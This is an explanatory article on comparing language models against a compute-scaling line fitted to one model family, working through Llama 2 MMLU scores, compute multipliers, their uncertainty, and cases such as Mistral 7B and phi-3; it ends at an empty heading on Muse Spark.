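# Comparing language models against a compute-scaling line fitted to one model family

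## Training compute, benchmark scores and power laws

A compute-scaling line is a straight line fitted to a chart of language models, with the amount of computation used to train each model on the horizontal axis and the share of a test's questions it gets wrong on the vertical axis. Researchers fit the line to several models of different sizes from one developer, then add another model to the chart. If that model falls below the line, its developers tend to describe it as more efficient to train.

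In a hypothetical example, the line fitted to an older model family gives an error rate of 40% at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training compute. A new model trained with the same compute has an error rate of 32%. The old line reaches 32% at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the older recipe would have needed five times the compute to match the new model. The gap is eight percentage points, and the compute multiplier, which is the figure given in the model's announcement, is five.

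Company announcements vary the procedure slightly. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta claimed that its new recipe matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta reversed the comparison, fitting its line to a series of small models, apparently trained with the new recipe, and comparing the older model with that line. In the launch post for Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported about 2.5 times better "scaling efficiency" than its earlier Kimi K2, and credited architecture, training and data together. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times less compute.

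### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token at each point in a long text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model. Developers usually then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task.

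Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimate of training compute that later work still uses. Call the number of parameters N. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Then comes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change, and it costs about twice as much: another 4N. That is 6N operations for each token. With D tokens of training text, the total is

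C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and by Magic's count the model has 31.7 billion active parameters. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × 31.7 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 2.95 × 10²⁴ operations. Many recent models send each token through only a small part of the network. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 blocks of parameters known as experts and activates 16 of them at a time. N includes only the active parameters, those used to process a given token, because the others add no arithmetic.

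The formula lets parameters and tokens stand in for each other. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 13.3 billion active parameters, well under half of Kimi K2's, but DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, about twice as many. Its total comes to 2.55 × 10²⁴, and the two models land close together on the horizontal axis although their developers spent the arithmetic quite differently. (Developers often prefer the smaller model with more text, even past the point where this gives the best result for the compute, since a small model is cheaper to run. The name for this is over-training.)

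The estimate is rough, partly because it ignores most of the compute used to relate each token to the tokens before it, which Kaplan and colleagues judged to be small for the models they studied. Researchers also disagree about which parameters to count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind counted all parameters in their 2022 work on a model named Chinchilla. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains this difference. An error of 10% in the count barely moves a point on an axis that spans several powers of ten.

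### Two ways to score a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and benchmark error is the share that a model gets wrong. Guessing limits how high this error goes on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that picks at random averages 25% correct, or 75% error, which is called the chance level. Two weak models may both score at this level even if one is slightly better, and their scores then don't show the difference.

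Many benchmark tasks are of little use for testing small models, because the models score close to chance. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until they become good enough at predicting text, even while they improve on other tasks.

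Pretraining loss measures that text prediction without any test questions. The researcher gives the model unseen text and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains the arithmetic through file compression. A token to which the model gave probability one half takes one bit to store, and a token with probability one eighth takes three. The loss is the average number of bits per token. Many researchers use natural logarithms instead of base 2, in which case the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 then gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

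OpenAI published this figure in November 2026 for 13 of its base models, using one held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Loss and benchmark error usually improve together, but they measure different things. Loss is an average over every token, including punctuation, while benchmark error depends on whether the final answer is right and on what happened after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149; much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov looked for the same effect in open-weight reasoning models in a November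 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with equal base-model perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose over time, about half as fast as the scores of the best open models.

A fair comparison of pretraining recipes should therefore use base models, but base models are hard to test. Magic found them so sensitive to prompt wording that it stopped having them generate answers and measured loss instead.

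A model that has read more text like the sample used to measure loss will predict that sample better, regardless of its other abilities. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not use loss on one fixed sample to rank models trained on text collections from different years. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Much of the dispute about the compute-scaling line is over whether benchmarks have the same problem.

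### Power laws and straight lines

A power law is a relation of the form

y = k × x^(−α).

Its characteristic property is that multiplying x by a given factor always shrinks y by the same proportion, wherever on the curve one starts. On ordinary axes the curve plunges and then seems to level off. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log k − α × log x,

which is the equation of a straight line. It falls by α for each unit that log x rises, and α, written as a positive number, is the slope in the sense used from here on. On logarithmic axes every tenfold increase in compute is a step of the same width, and under a power law every such step brings a drop of the same height.

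Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on a single collection of web pages. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven powers of ten. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5%. For compute, with the best choice of model size, the slope was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

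No such line can go on for ever. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor into the formula:

L = E + A / N^p + B / D^q.

Here E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and tokens increase. The constants A, B, p and q come from fitting the formula to data. The part of the loss above E follows a power law in compute, provided parameters and tokens grow in step. For example, if E is 1.5 and the part above it halves from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 each time compute grows by a fixed factor, the total loss falls from 2.5 to 2 to 1.75, a drop of 20% and then 12.5%. On log-log axes, the part above E therefore forms a straight line against compute, while the total loss forms a curve.

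Developers use these laws mainly to decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, as Weng (2026) stresses in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Kaplan and colleagues would have put most of any increase into a larger model, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about evenly. For this purpose, a developer compares its own models, changing only their size and the amount of training text. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) defines the laws as applying to models with the same architecture and training data. So do Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, who call such a set of models a model family. When they fitted Hoffmann's formula to many published families, all five constants often differed dramatically between families. Within a family, the best predictions of a larger model's loss were typically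 within about 4% of the actual value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the power law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

Benchmark error has weaker credentials than that. Gadre and colleagues looked for a rule connecting it to loss and settled on

error = ε − h × e^(−γ × loss),

where ε, h and γ are again fitted constants. It worked well for averages. From experiments that took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters over their 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Single tasks were much harder to predict.

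Substituting a power law for loss into this formula gives a curve of benchmark error against compute that flattens at both ends. With very little compute, the loss is high, the second term nearly vanishes, and the error stays close to ε, which is roughly the error rate from guessing. With a great deal of compute, the loss approaches its floor and so does the error. A straight line on logarithmic axes can fit the declining stretch in between quite well, particularly if the model family spans only a few powers of ten in compute, but the laws of 2020 and 2022 don't guarantee that the next model will stay on that line.

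Gadre and colleagues also specify that aggregate performance is predictable from perplexity when models share the same training data. A new model from another developer almost never meets this condition.

### What the distance might mean

Estimates of compute efficiency can depend heavily on the choice of test. Magic fitted curves to the loss of its own models and calculated that its recipe needs 21 times less compute to match DeepSeek V4 Pro on held-out mathematics papers, and 120 times less on held-out computer science papers. Both comparisons use the same two recipes and the same count of DeepSeek's operations, so a single efficiency number cannot describe both results. Magic, which wants to build coding agents, openly favours some subjects over others when it chooses its training text. These figures are based on loss rather than benchmark error, but choosing a benchmark also means choosing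 which subjects to test.

A model's distance from another family's line may reflect training efficiency, in which case the multiplier gives the factor by which the new recipe gets more ability from each operation. It may instead reflect how closely the training data resemble the test, in which case the older family could close much of the gap if its developer gave it similar preparation. Or the distance may mix so many causes that it is of little use without another measure, such as pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for developers to adopt that measure for comparing their models.

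## How the line is fitted and how a new model is read against it

Comparing a new model with an older family requires a table of scores, one regression and a line of algebra. Meta's Llama 2 family is old, but it makes a good worked example because *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports the size, token count and benchmark scores of all four base models.

### Choosing and scoring the reference family

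The multiplier depends heavily on which model family the line is fitted to. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model that gains depth during training. It needed 1.8 times less compute to reach its loss than standard models trained on the same text. It needed about 20 times less than OpenAI's GPT-3 13B, from 2020, to reach the same score on a set of benchmarks called CORE. The two figures use different tests, but much of the difference probably comes from six years of other improvements, which the team's own standard models also have.

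In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined the same kind of ratio, called it "compute-equivalent gain", and noted that it is relative to a model family. They used it to measure techniques that developers add after training. Their definition requires compute-optimal training, meaning that no smaller amount of compute would reach the same score, and few published families meet that condition.

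All the models have to answer the same questions with the same prompts. Davidson and colleagues estimated that prompting a model to think step by step improves its results on many benchmarks as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold would. Many of the multipliers that developers announce for a whole new recipe are no larger. Published tables sometimes compare scores obtained with different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores of 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only GPT-4's prompts included worked reasoning.

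Touvron and colleagues evaluated all their own models with one internal library. For two rival families, MPT and Falcon, they used the better of their own result and any published one. MMLU, the benchmark in this example, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and each prompt began with five solved examples. Meta trained every Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, so training the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, took 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

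| Llama 2 model | Training compute | MMLU score | Benchmark error | Error on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3% | 54.7% | 53.8% |
| 13B | 1.56 × 10²³ | 54.8% | 45.2% | 46.5% |
| 34B | 4.08 × 10²³ | 62.6% | 37.4% | 37.0% |
| 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9% | 31.1% | 31.1% |

### Fitting the line

The last column comes from an ordinary least-squares regression. Let x be the logarithm of a model's compute and y the logarithm of its error. The regression picks the straight line for which the squared vertical distances from the points add up to the smallest total, and its slope is

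α = −Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where Σ means the sum over the models, and x̄ and ȳ are averages. The minus sign makes α positive. With logarithms to base 10, the Llama 2 scores give α = 0.140 / 0.588 = 0.238, and any other base would give the same slope. The whole line is

error = 41.2% × (C / 2.59 × 10²³)^(−0.238).

The figure 2.59 × 10²³ is the middle of the four compute values on the logarithmic axis.

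With a slope of α = 0.238, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−α), or 0.58. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or about 18 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives the same expression for the part of pretraining loss above its floor, and notes that the required compute grows very fast as the slope gets small.

The fit looks good, with no model more than 1.3 percentage points off the line. But the slope varies between successive models, from 0.31 between 7B and 13B to 0.20 between 13B and 34B and 0.26 between 34B and 70B. Training every model on the same number of tokens also biases the slope, because the small models are much more over-trained for their size than the large ones.

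### From the gap to a compute multiplier

Write the reference line as error = k × C^(−α). Suppose a new model used compute C₁ and has error e₁. At C₁ the line gives

e₀ = k × C₁^(−α).

The reference family would reach the new model's error at some other compute, C₂, for which

e₁ = k × C₂^(−α).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes k and leaves e₀/e₁ = (C₂/C₁)^α. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives the compute multiplier:

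C₂/C₁ = (e₀ / e₁)^(1/α).

The gap is therefore a vertical distance on the chart and the multiplier a horizontal one, and the slope converts one into the other.

For example, an invented model has 2.6 × 10²³ operations of training compute and an MMLU error of 37.0%. The Llama 2 line gives 41.1% at that compute, so the gap is 4.1 points and the new model's error is a tenth lower. The multiplier is (41.1/37.0)^(1/0.238), or 1.56, so Llama 2 would need about 4.05 × 10²³ operations to reach the same error. As a check, the Llama 2 34B model used almost exactly that amount and had an error of 37.4%.

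So a 10% improvement in error is read as nearly 60% more effective compute. A shallower line magnifies the improvement even more. At Kaplan and colleagues' slope of about 0.05, a loss 10% below the line gives a compute multiplier of about 8.

The same method applies to real models. The 65B model in Llama 1, Meta's previous family, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and had an MMLU error of 36.6%. Llama 2 70B beats it by 5.5 points, but used about 1.5 times the compute. At the older model's compute, the Llama 2 line gives an error of 34.5%, so the gap at equal compute is only about 2.1 points. The multiplier is 0.78, meaning the Llama 2 recipe would need 0.78 times the compute to match the older model. The other three Llama 1 models give multipliers of 0.91, 1.14 and 0.84, in order of size. Taken alone, the 1.14 for the 13B model would suggest that Meta's recipe had got worse.

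Chen and colleagues avoid some of this noise by fitting a curve to each recipe and comparing the compute at which the two curves reach the same loss. This requires several sizes of both the new model and the old one. It also lets the multiplier vary with scale, as it must when the curves have different slopes.

### What four points can establish

A straight line has two constants, so fitting one to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. In the Llama 2 fit the scatter is small, about 2.4% of the error, and the standard error of α is 0.0136. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side in a large sample, but 4.3 with two degrees of freedom, according to Student's t-distribution. The interval for α therefore runs from 0.18 to 0.30. Halving the error would take 48 times the compute if α is 0.18 and 10 times if it is 0.30.

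The bootstrap, another common way to estimate uncertainty, refits the line to many random resamplings of the data, but it is of little help here. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes a bootstrap from three points as "essentially degenerate", because three points leave a line on logarithmic axes almost no freedom, and uses four points instead as a more conservative choice.

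Uncertainty in both the slope and the height of the line makes the multiplier uncertain. For the invented model, which is in the middle of the data, the two together give a 95% interval of 1.25 to 2.1. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses roughly this type of interval, built from the uncertainty of the fitted constants and Student's t, to compare models that link images with text.

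Such an interval covers uncertainty in the line's position, but individual models also scatter around the line. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that bootstrap intervals omit this scatter and so are too narrow for predicting a new result. If new models scatter as much as Llama 2 models do, the interval widens to between 0.96 and 2.7, which includes 1. The invented model could therefore just about be an ordinary member of the Llama 2 family with a lucky score. Scatter is often the larger source of uncertainty. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which calculates prediction intervals for scores on public leaderboards, attributes most of their width to scatter rather than to errors in estimating the law.

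The calculations so far are interpolation, because the invented model's compute lies between that of the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. New models often use more compute than any model in the reference family. Kimi K2, for example, used 3.5 times as much as Llama 2 70B. At ten times the compute of the 70B model, the line gives an error of 18.0%, with a 95% interval from 14.6% to 22.2%. A model with an error of 16.2%, again a tenth below the line, still gets a multiplier of 1.56, but the multiplier's interval, including scatter, now runs from 0.64 to 6.3.

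Large multipliers involve extrapolation even when the new model's compute is within the range of the data, because the calculation also needs the compute at which the reference family would match the new model's performance. The largest Llama 2 model used ten times the compute of the smallest, so any multiplier above ten read from the Llama 2 line depends on at least one compute value outside that range.

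Loss can be extrapolated much further than this. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Universal scaling law* (2026) forecasts the training curve of a large Microsoft model across a factor of about 130 in compute. The forecast comes within 0.3% of the model's final loss, though the fit also uses three early measurements of that model.

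### Evidence from a thousand fitted laws

Choshen and colleagues collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. The best error was typically about 4%, which is close to the lowest one could expect, since retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. They also found no widely adopted change in training methods that was originally justified by a difference of less than 4%.

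They consider predictions that are off by up to 20% still useful for many choices between recipes, which seems generous. Their crude baseline, which assumed that the largest model in a family would do no better than the best of the smaller ones, was off by 18% on average.

Even a 4% error may be too large for estimating compute multipliers. At a slope of 0.05, a 4% error in predicted loss shifts the multiplier by a factor of 2.2. The same percentage error on the Llama 2 benchmark line would shift it by only 18%, but Choshen and colleagues fitted their laws to loss, so their accuracy figures don't apply to benchmark error.

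They recommend using at least five models, preferably of different sizes, because one unusual model can distort a fit based on only a few. They also recommend including checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), except those from the first 10 billion tokens. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, excluding those early checkpoints cut the prediction error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. The Llama 2 example has one model fewer than they recommend and no checkpoints.

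When a family has too few models to fit a line, a researcher can use constants from another family. Choshen and colleagues took the constants that describe the effect of model size from an earlier study and estimated the rest from the family in question. In the OLMo family, this method predicted the loss of a 7B model from checkpoints of a 1B model to within 1%. It was much less accurate for OPT's 175B model, with errors of 37% when the largest model in the fit had 8.7 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion, and 15% when it had 30 billion.

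The same trade-off applies to a benchmark line. Suppose only one member of the reference family has a published score, and someone draws a line through it with a borrowed slope. If a new model used the same compute as that member, the slope does not affect the gap between the new model and the line, but it does affect the multiplier calculated from that gap. A multiplier of 1.56 with a slope of 0.238 becomes 1.8 with a slope of 0.18, or 1.4 with 0.30. If the new model used ten times the compute, the slope also changes the error the line predicts. Starting from 40%, the predicted error falls to 26% with a slope of 0.18 and to 20% with 0.30.

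### Guessing and scores near chance

The usual correction for guessing rescales accuracy so that the chance level, 25% on a four-option test, counts as zero:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

This divides every error by 0.75, which moves all the points up by the same distance on a logarithmic axis, so the intercept changes but the slope does not. The multiplier doesn't change either, because it depends on the ratio of two errors and the 0.75 cancels.

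The correction does not work for a model that scores close to chance. A power law has no upper limit, so the error on the line keeps rising as compute falls, while real errors stop at about 75%. The Llama 2 line passes 75% at 2.1 × 10²² operations, a quarter of what the 7B model used, and below 6 × 10²¹ it gives errors above 100%. In Touvron and colleagues' table, Falcon 7B scored 26.2% on MMLU and MPT 7B scored 26.8%, both close to chance. If either were the lowest point on a fitted line, the slope would depend partly on a model that barely beat chance.

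Researchers usually drop models that score near chance. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. They also measured the chance level, rather than assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten very small models.

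On tests without answer options, the chance level is close to zero, but the same difficulty arises. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied Delphi, an open model family with twelve levels of compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Its models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² operations, and the largest scores 25.9%. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the models with up to 10²⁰ operations underpredicted the largest model's score by 13 points. Adding models with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

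To fix this, they make the test gradually easier, either by putting part of a worked solution into the prompt or by letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token, and measure how accuracy rises with the amount of help. They then fit a single formula for accuracy as a function of help and compute, and set the help to zero to predict accuracy on the original test. The best version, which uses the stronger model, used the same small models to predict the largest Delphi model's score to within 3 points. The method needs new test runs on every model, so nobody can apply it to published scores.

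### Other curves through the same scores

The main alternatives to a power law in benchmark error use the logarithm of accuracy or a curve that levels off. OpenAI took the first route when it predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that

average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−b)

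held approximately for smaller models, and extended the curve to GPT-4 from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

The formula averages the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, which is different from taking the logarithm of the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, and the negative natural logarithm of that is 0.69. The average of the two problems' negative logarithms is 1.20. Hard problems therefore have a large effect on the result, and a problem that a model never solves would make it infinite. OpenAI restricted the formula to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The prediction, which OpenAI recorded before training finished, was very accurate for the one group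 it displays. It was almost as good for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The extrapolation is impressive, but OpenAI selected the quantity carefully, and a reader can't calculate it from a model's overall score alone.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a version that does start from the overall pass rate. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their formula adds a floor:

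−log(pass rate) = E + A × C^(−α).

When each model had one attempt per GSM8K problem, α was about 0.12 and the floor E was about 2. Taken literally, a floor of 2 means that no amount of compute would let a Pythia model solve more than about 14% of the problems. When each model had 10,000 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, α rose to about 0.38 and the floor vanished. The models and problems were the same, so the slope depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model family.

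They also left the higher-compute models out of the fit and tried to predict the largest model's result. For a single attempt, the prediction worked only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, and even then the predicted −log(pass rate) was off by about 10%. With only smaller models, the fitted constants were unreliable.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got better results from a simpler formula without a floor, −log(accuracy) = A × C^(−α), with accuracy corrected for chance on multiple-choice tests. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible curve with a bend. GSM8K had the largest error, at 5.6 points. In a separate comparison, methods that predict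 loss and then convert it to accuracy had about three times the error of the direct formula. The models all came from a single recipe, and the extrapolation was short. An error of 2 points near the middle of the Llama 2 line would still change a multiplier by more than 20%.

Accuracy may have a ceiling below 100%, because some benchmark questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, as Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge. To allow for this, one subtracts a floor from the error before taking logarithms, and the choice of floor affects the slope. For example, assuming that 5% of MMLU questions are unanswerable raises the Llama 2 slope from 0.238 to 0.271. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found the same effect for loss, where the exponent of a single power law changes with the level at which the curve is assumed to flatten.

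The table below applies four formulas to the same four Llama 2 scores. The last two formulas use accuracy corrected for chance, and the S-curve rises from the chance level to 100% as the logarithm of compute increases. The table also uses the two invented models from above, one with an error of 37.0% in the middle of the Llama 2 range and one with an error of 16.2% at ten times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

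| Formula | Multiplier, model inside the range | Llama 2 error predicted at 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Multiplier, model at 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in error | 1.56 | 18.0% | 1.56 |
| Power law in error above a 5% floor | 1.55 | 19.0% | 2.3 |
| Power law in −log(accuracy) | 1.63 | 15.0% | 0.79 |
| S-curve in log compute | 1.68 | 11.9% | 0.50 |

Within the compute range of the fitted models, the choice of formula matters less than the scatter of the scores. At ten times the largest model's compute, whether the new model comes out better than Llama 2 depends on the formula. The power law in error fits the four scores slightly better than the last two formulas do, but every formula comes within two and a half points of every score, and four models are too few to determine which formula is best.

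## The case for reading the gap as training efficiency

The most direct reading of a compute multiplier is that the new recipe reaches the same result with that many times less compute. A recipe covers everything a developer chooses for pretraining, including the architecture, the data and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Anson Ho defines progress this broadly in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He says software has improved when developers need less training compute to reach a given capability, whether because of better algorithms or better data. He thinks the usual term, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer, because most of the progress may come from data.

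A company deciding whether to pay for a training run wants to know how good a model its budget will buy. If filtering the data saves as much compute as a better optimiser would, the two are worth the same to the company. Microsoft makes a more technical argument in its *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), which is that scaling laws assume a fixed source of data, but developers can now use existing language models to filter web pages and write new training text. A comparison that held the data fixed would leave out what Microsoft had mainly worked on.

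Unlike a league table, the line also controls for scale. Llama 2 70B beats Llama 2 7B by 23.6 points on MMLU, but Meta trained both with the same recipe, and both have multipliers close to 1 on the Llama 2 line. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scores 68.8% on the same benchmark, and Llama 2 70B scores 68.9%. The two are nearly tied in a league table, but comparing them against the line also accounts for compute, and Llama 2 70B took about eleven times as much to train.

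All of this assumes the benchmark score is the result the buyer wants. If a developer trained on the test task, some of the saving may not carry over to other tasks.

### Equivalent sizes in the Mistral 7B report

An early comparison of this kind used parameters instead of compute. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) introduced a model from Mistral AI and calculated its "equivalent model sizes" in the Llama 2 family, meaning the number of parameters a Llama 2 model would need to match its scores. The researchers ran all the benchmarks themselves, on both their own model and Meta's. Mistral 7B performed like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning, reading comprehension and MMLU. The ratio was only 1.9 on tests of factual knowledge, which the researchers thought was probably because a small model has limited room to store facts.

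The Llama 2 line fitted earlier gives a similar result. Mistral 7B scored 60.1% on MMLU, an error of 39.9%, and the line reaches that error at 2.96 × 10²³ operations. Every Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so a Llama 2 model trained with that much compute would have about 25 billion parameters, three and a half times as many as Mistral 7B.

But this ratio doesn't by itself measure training efficiency, which also depends on the number of training tokens, and Mistral did not publish that number. If Mistral 7B was trained on 7 trillion tokens, it took as much compute as the 25-billion-parameter Llama 2 model it matches, and its compute multiplier is 1. With 2 trillion tokens, the multiplier would be about 3.5. The equivalent size does show that the model takes little compute to run for its quality, which was the point that interested Jiang and colleagues. They concluded that developers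 should weigh capability, training cost and the cost of running the model, whereas scaling laws had considered only the first two.

### Phi-3 on the Llama 2 line

Microsoft's phi-3 report plots the logarithm of MMLU error against the logarithm of model size for the four Llama 2 models and for phi-1.5, phi-2, phi-3-mini and phi-3-small. Microsoft enlarged and changed the training data from one phi generation to the next, so the phi models aren't a family in the strict sense. The architecture changed less, and phi-3-mini has a similar block structure to Llama 2 and uses the same tokenizer. Most of its advantage over Llama 2 therefore presumably comes from the data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and text written by language models.

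A plot against parameters hides how much text each model read. Phi-3-mini has little more than half the parameters of Llama 2 7B, but Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion = 7.5 × 10²² operations, only 10% less than Llama 2 7B's. At that compute the Llama 2 line gives an error of 55.3%, and phi-3-mini's reported error is 31.2%. The multiplier is

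(55.3 / 31.2)^(1/0.238) ≈ 11.

This figure hardly depends on the fit, because Llama 2 70B has almost the same error as phi-3-mini and used 11 times the compute.

The same calculation works for three other phi models, using the MMLU scores in Microsoft's table. The last column gives the multiplier a reader would get from the plot against parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU error | Multiplier by compute | Multiplier by size |
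|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | 43.7% | 9 | 6 |
| phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 31.2% | 11 | 18 |
| phi-3-small | 7 billion | 4.8 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 24.3% | 12 | 28 |
| phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 22.0% | 9 | 22 |

The two columns differ by the ratio of the model's tokens to Llama 2's 2 trillion. Measured by size, phi-3-small appears more than four times as efficient as phi-2, mostly because it was trained on more text. Measured by compute, the advantage is steady, with all four models between 9 and 12 even though their training compute varies by a factor of nearly 18. The last two multipliers are less certain because they require extending the Llama 2 line to three or four times the compute of its largest model. Microsoft noticed that some benchmarks improved much less between 7 and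 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion, and suggested that its data mix was not yet right for the larger model.

The headline figure also compares phi-3-mini, which Microsoft describes as already fine-tuned for chat, with Llama 2 base models. The report gives no MMLU score for phi-3-mini before tuning. If tuning added five points, the base model's error would be 36.2% and the multiplier would drop from 11 to 6. Phi-2 provides a partial check because Microsoft released it without instruction tuning. Its multiplier is still about 9, so tuning is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

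Differences in testing also affect the multiplier. Microsoft tested all the models in its table with an internal tool, and Mistral 7B scored 61.7% on MMLU, 1.6 points more than in Mistral's own report. Subtracting the same 1.6 points from phi-3-mini's score would lower its multiplier to 9.

Phi-3-mini's training recipe gives it a large advantage in reasoning but none on trivia. It answers 64.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Llama 2 7B scored 63.8% in Mistral's tests with nearly the same training compute. That makes the multiplier about 1. It may be lower, because Microsoft's tool gave Mistral 7B a TriviaQA score five points higher than Mistral's did. Microsoft intended something like this trade-off. It removed facts such as the result of a particular Premier League match from the training text to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning, and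 called the approach a "data optimal regime".

Nathan Lambert discussed these models in *Phi 3 and Arctic* (2024), a post in the newsletter Interconnects. He had been plotting the MMLU scores of open models against their training compute. He expected Snowflake's Arctic to depart from the trend because it activates only 17 billion of its 480 billion parameters for each token. It did not, but the phi models were clear outliers. Some people accused Microsoft of training on the test questions. Lambert thought that accusation missed the point, because the phi models learn from textbook-like material, and textbooks contain a lot of text that resembles MMLU in content and format. In his small sample, then, the model with an unusual architecture stayed near the trend, while those trained on unusual data did not. This is compatible with the efficiency reading, since data are part of the training recipe,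 but it also fits the rival explanation that the phi models scored well because their training data resemble the test.

### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark

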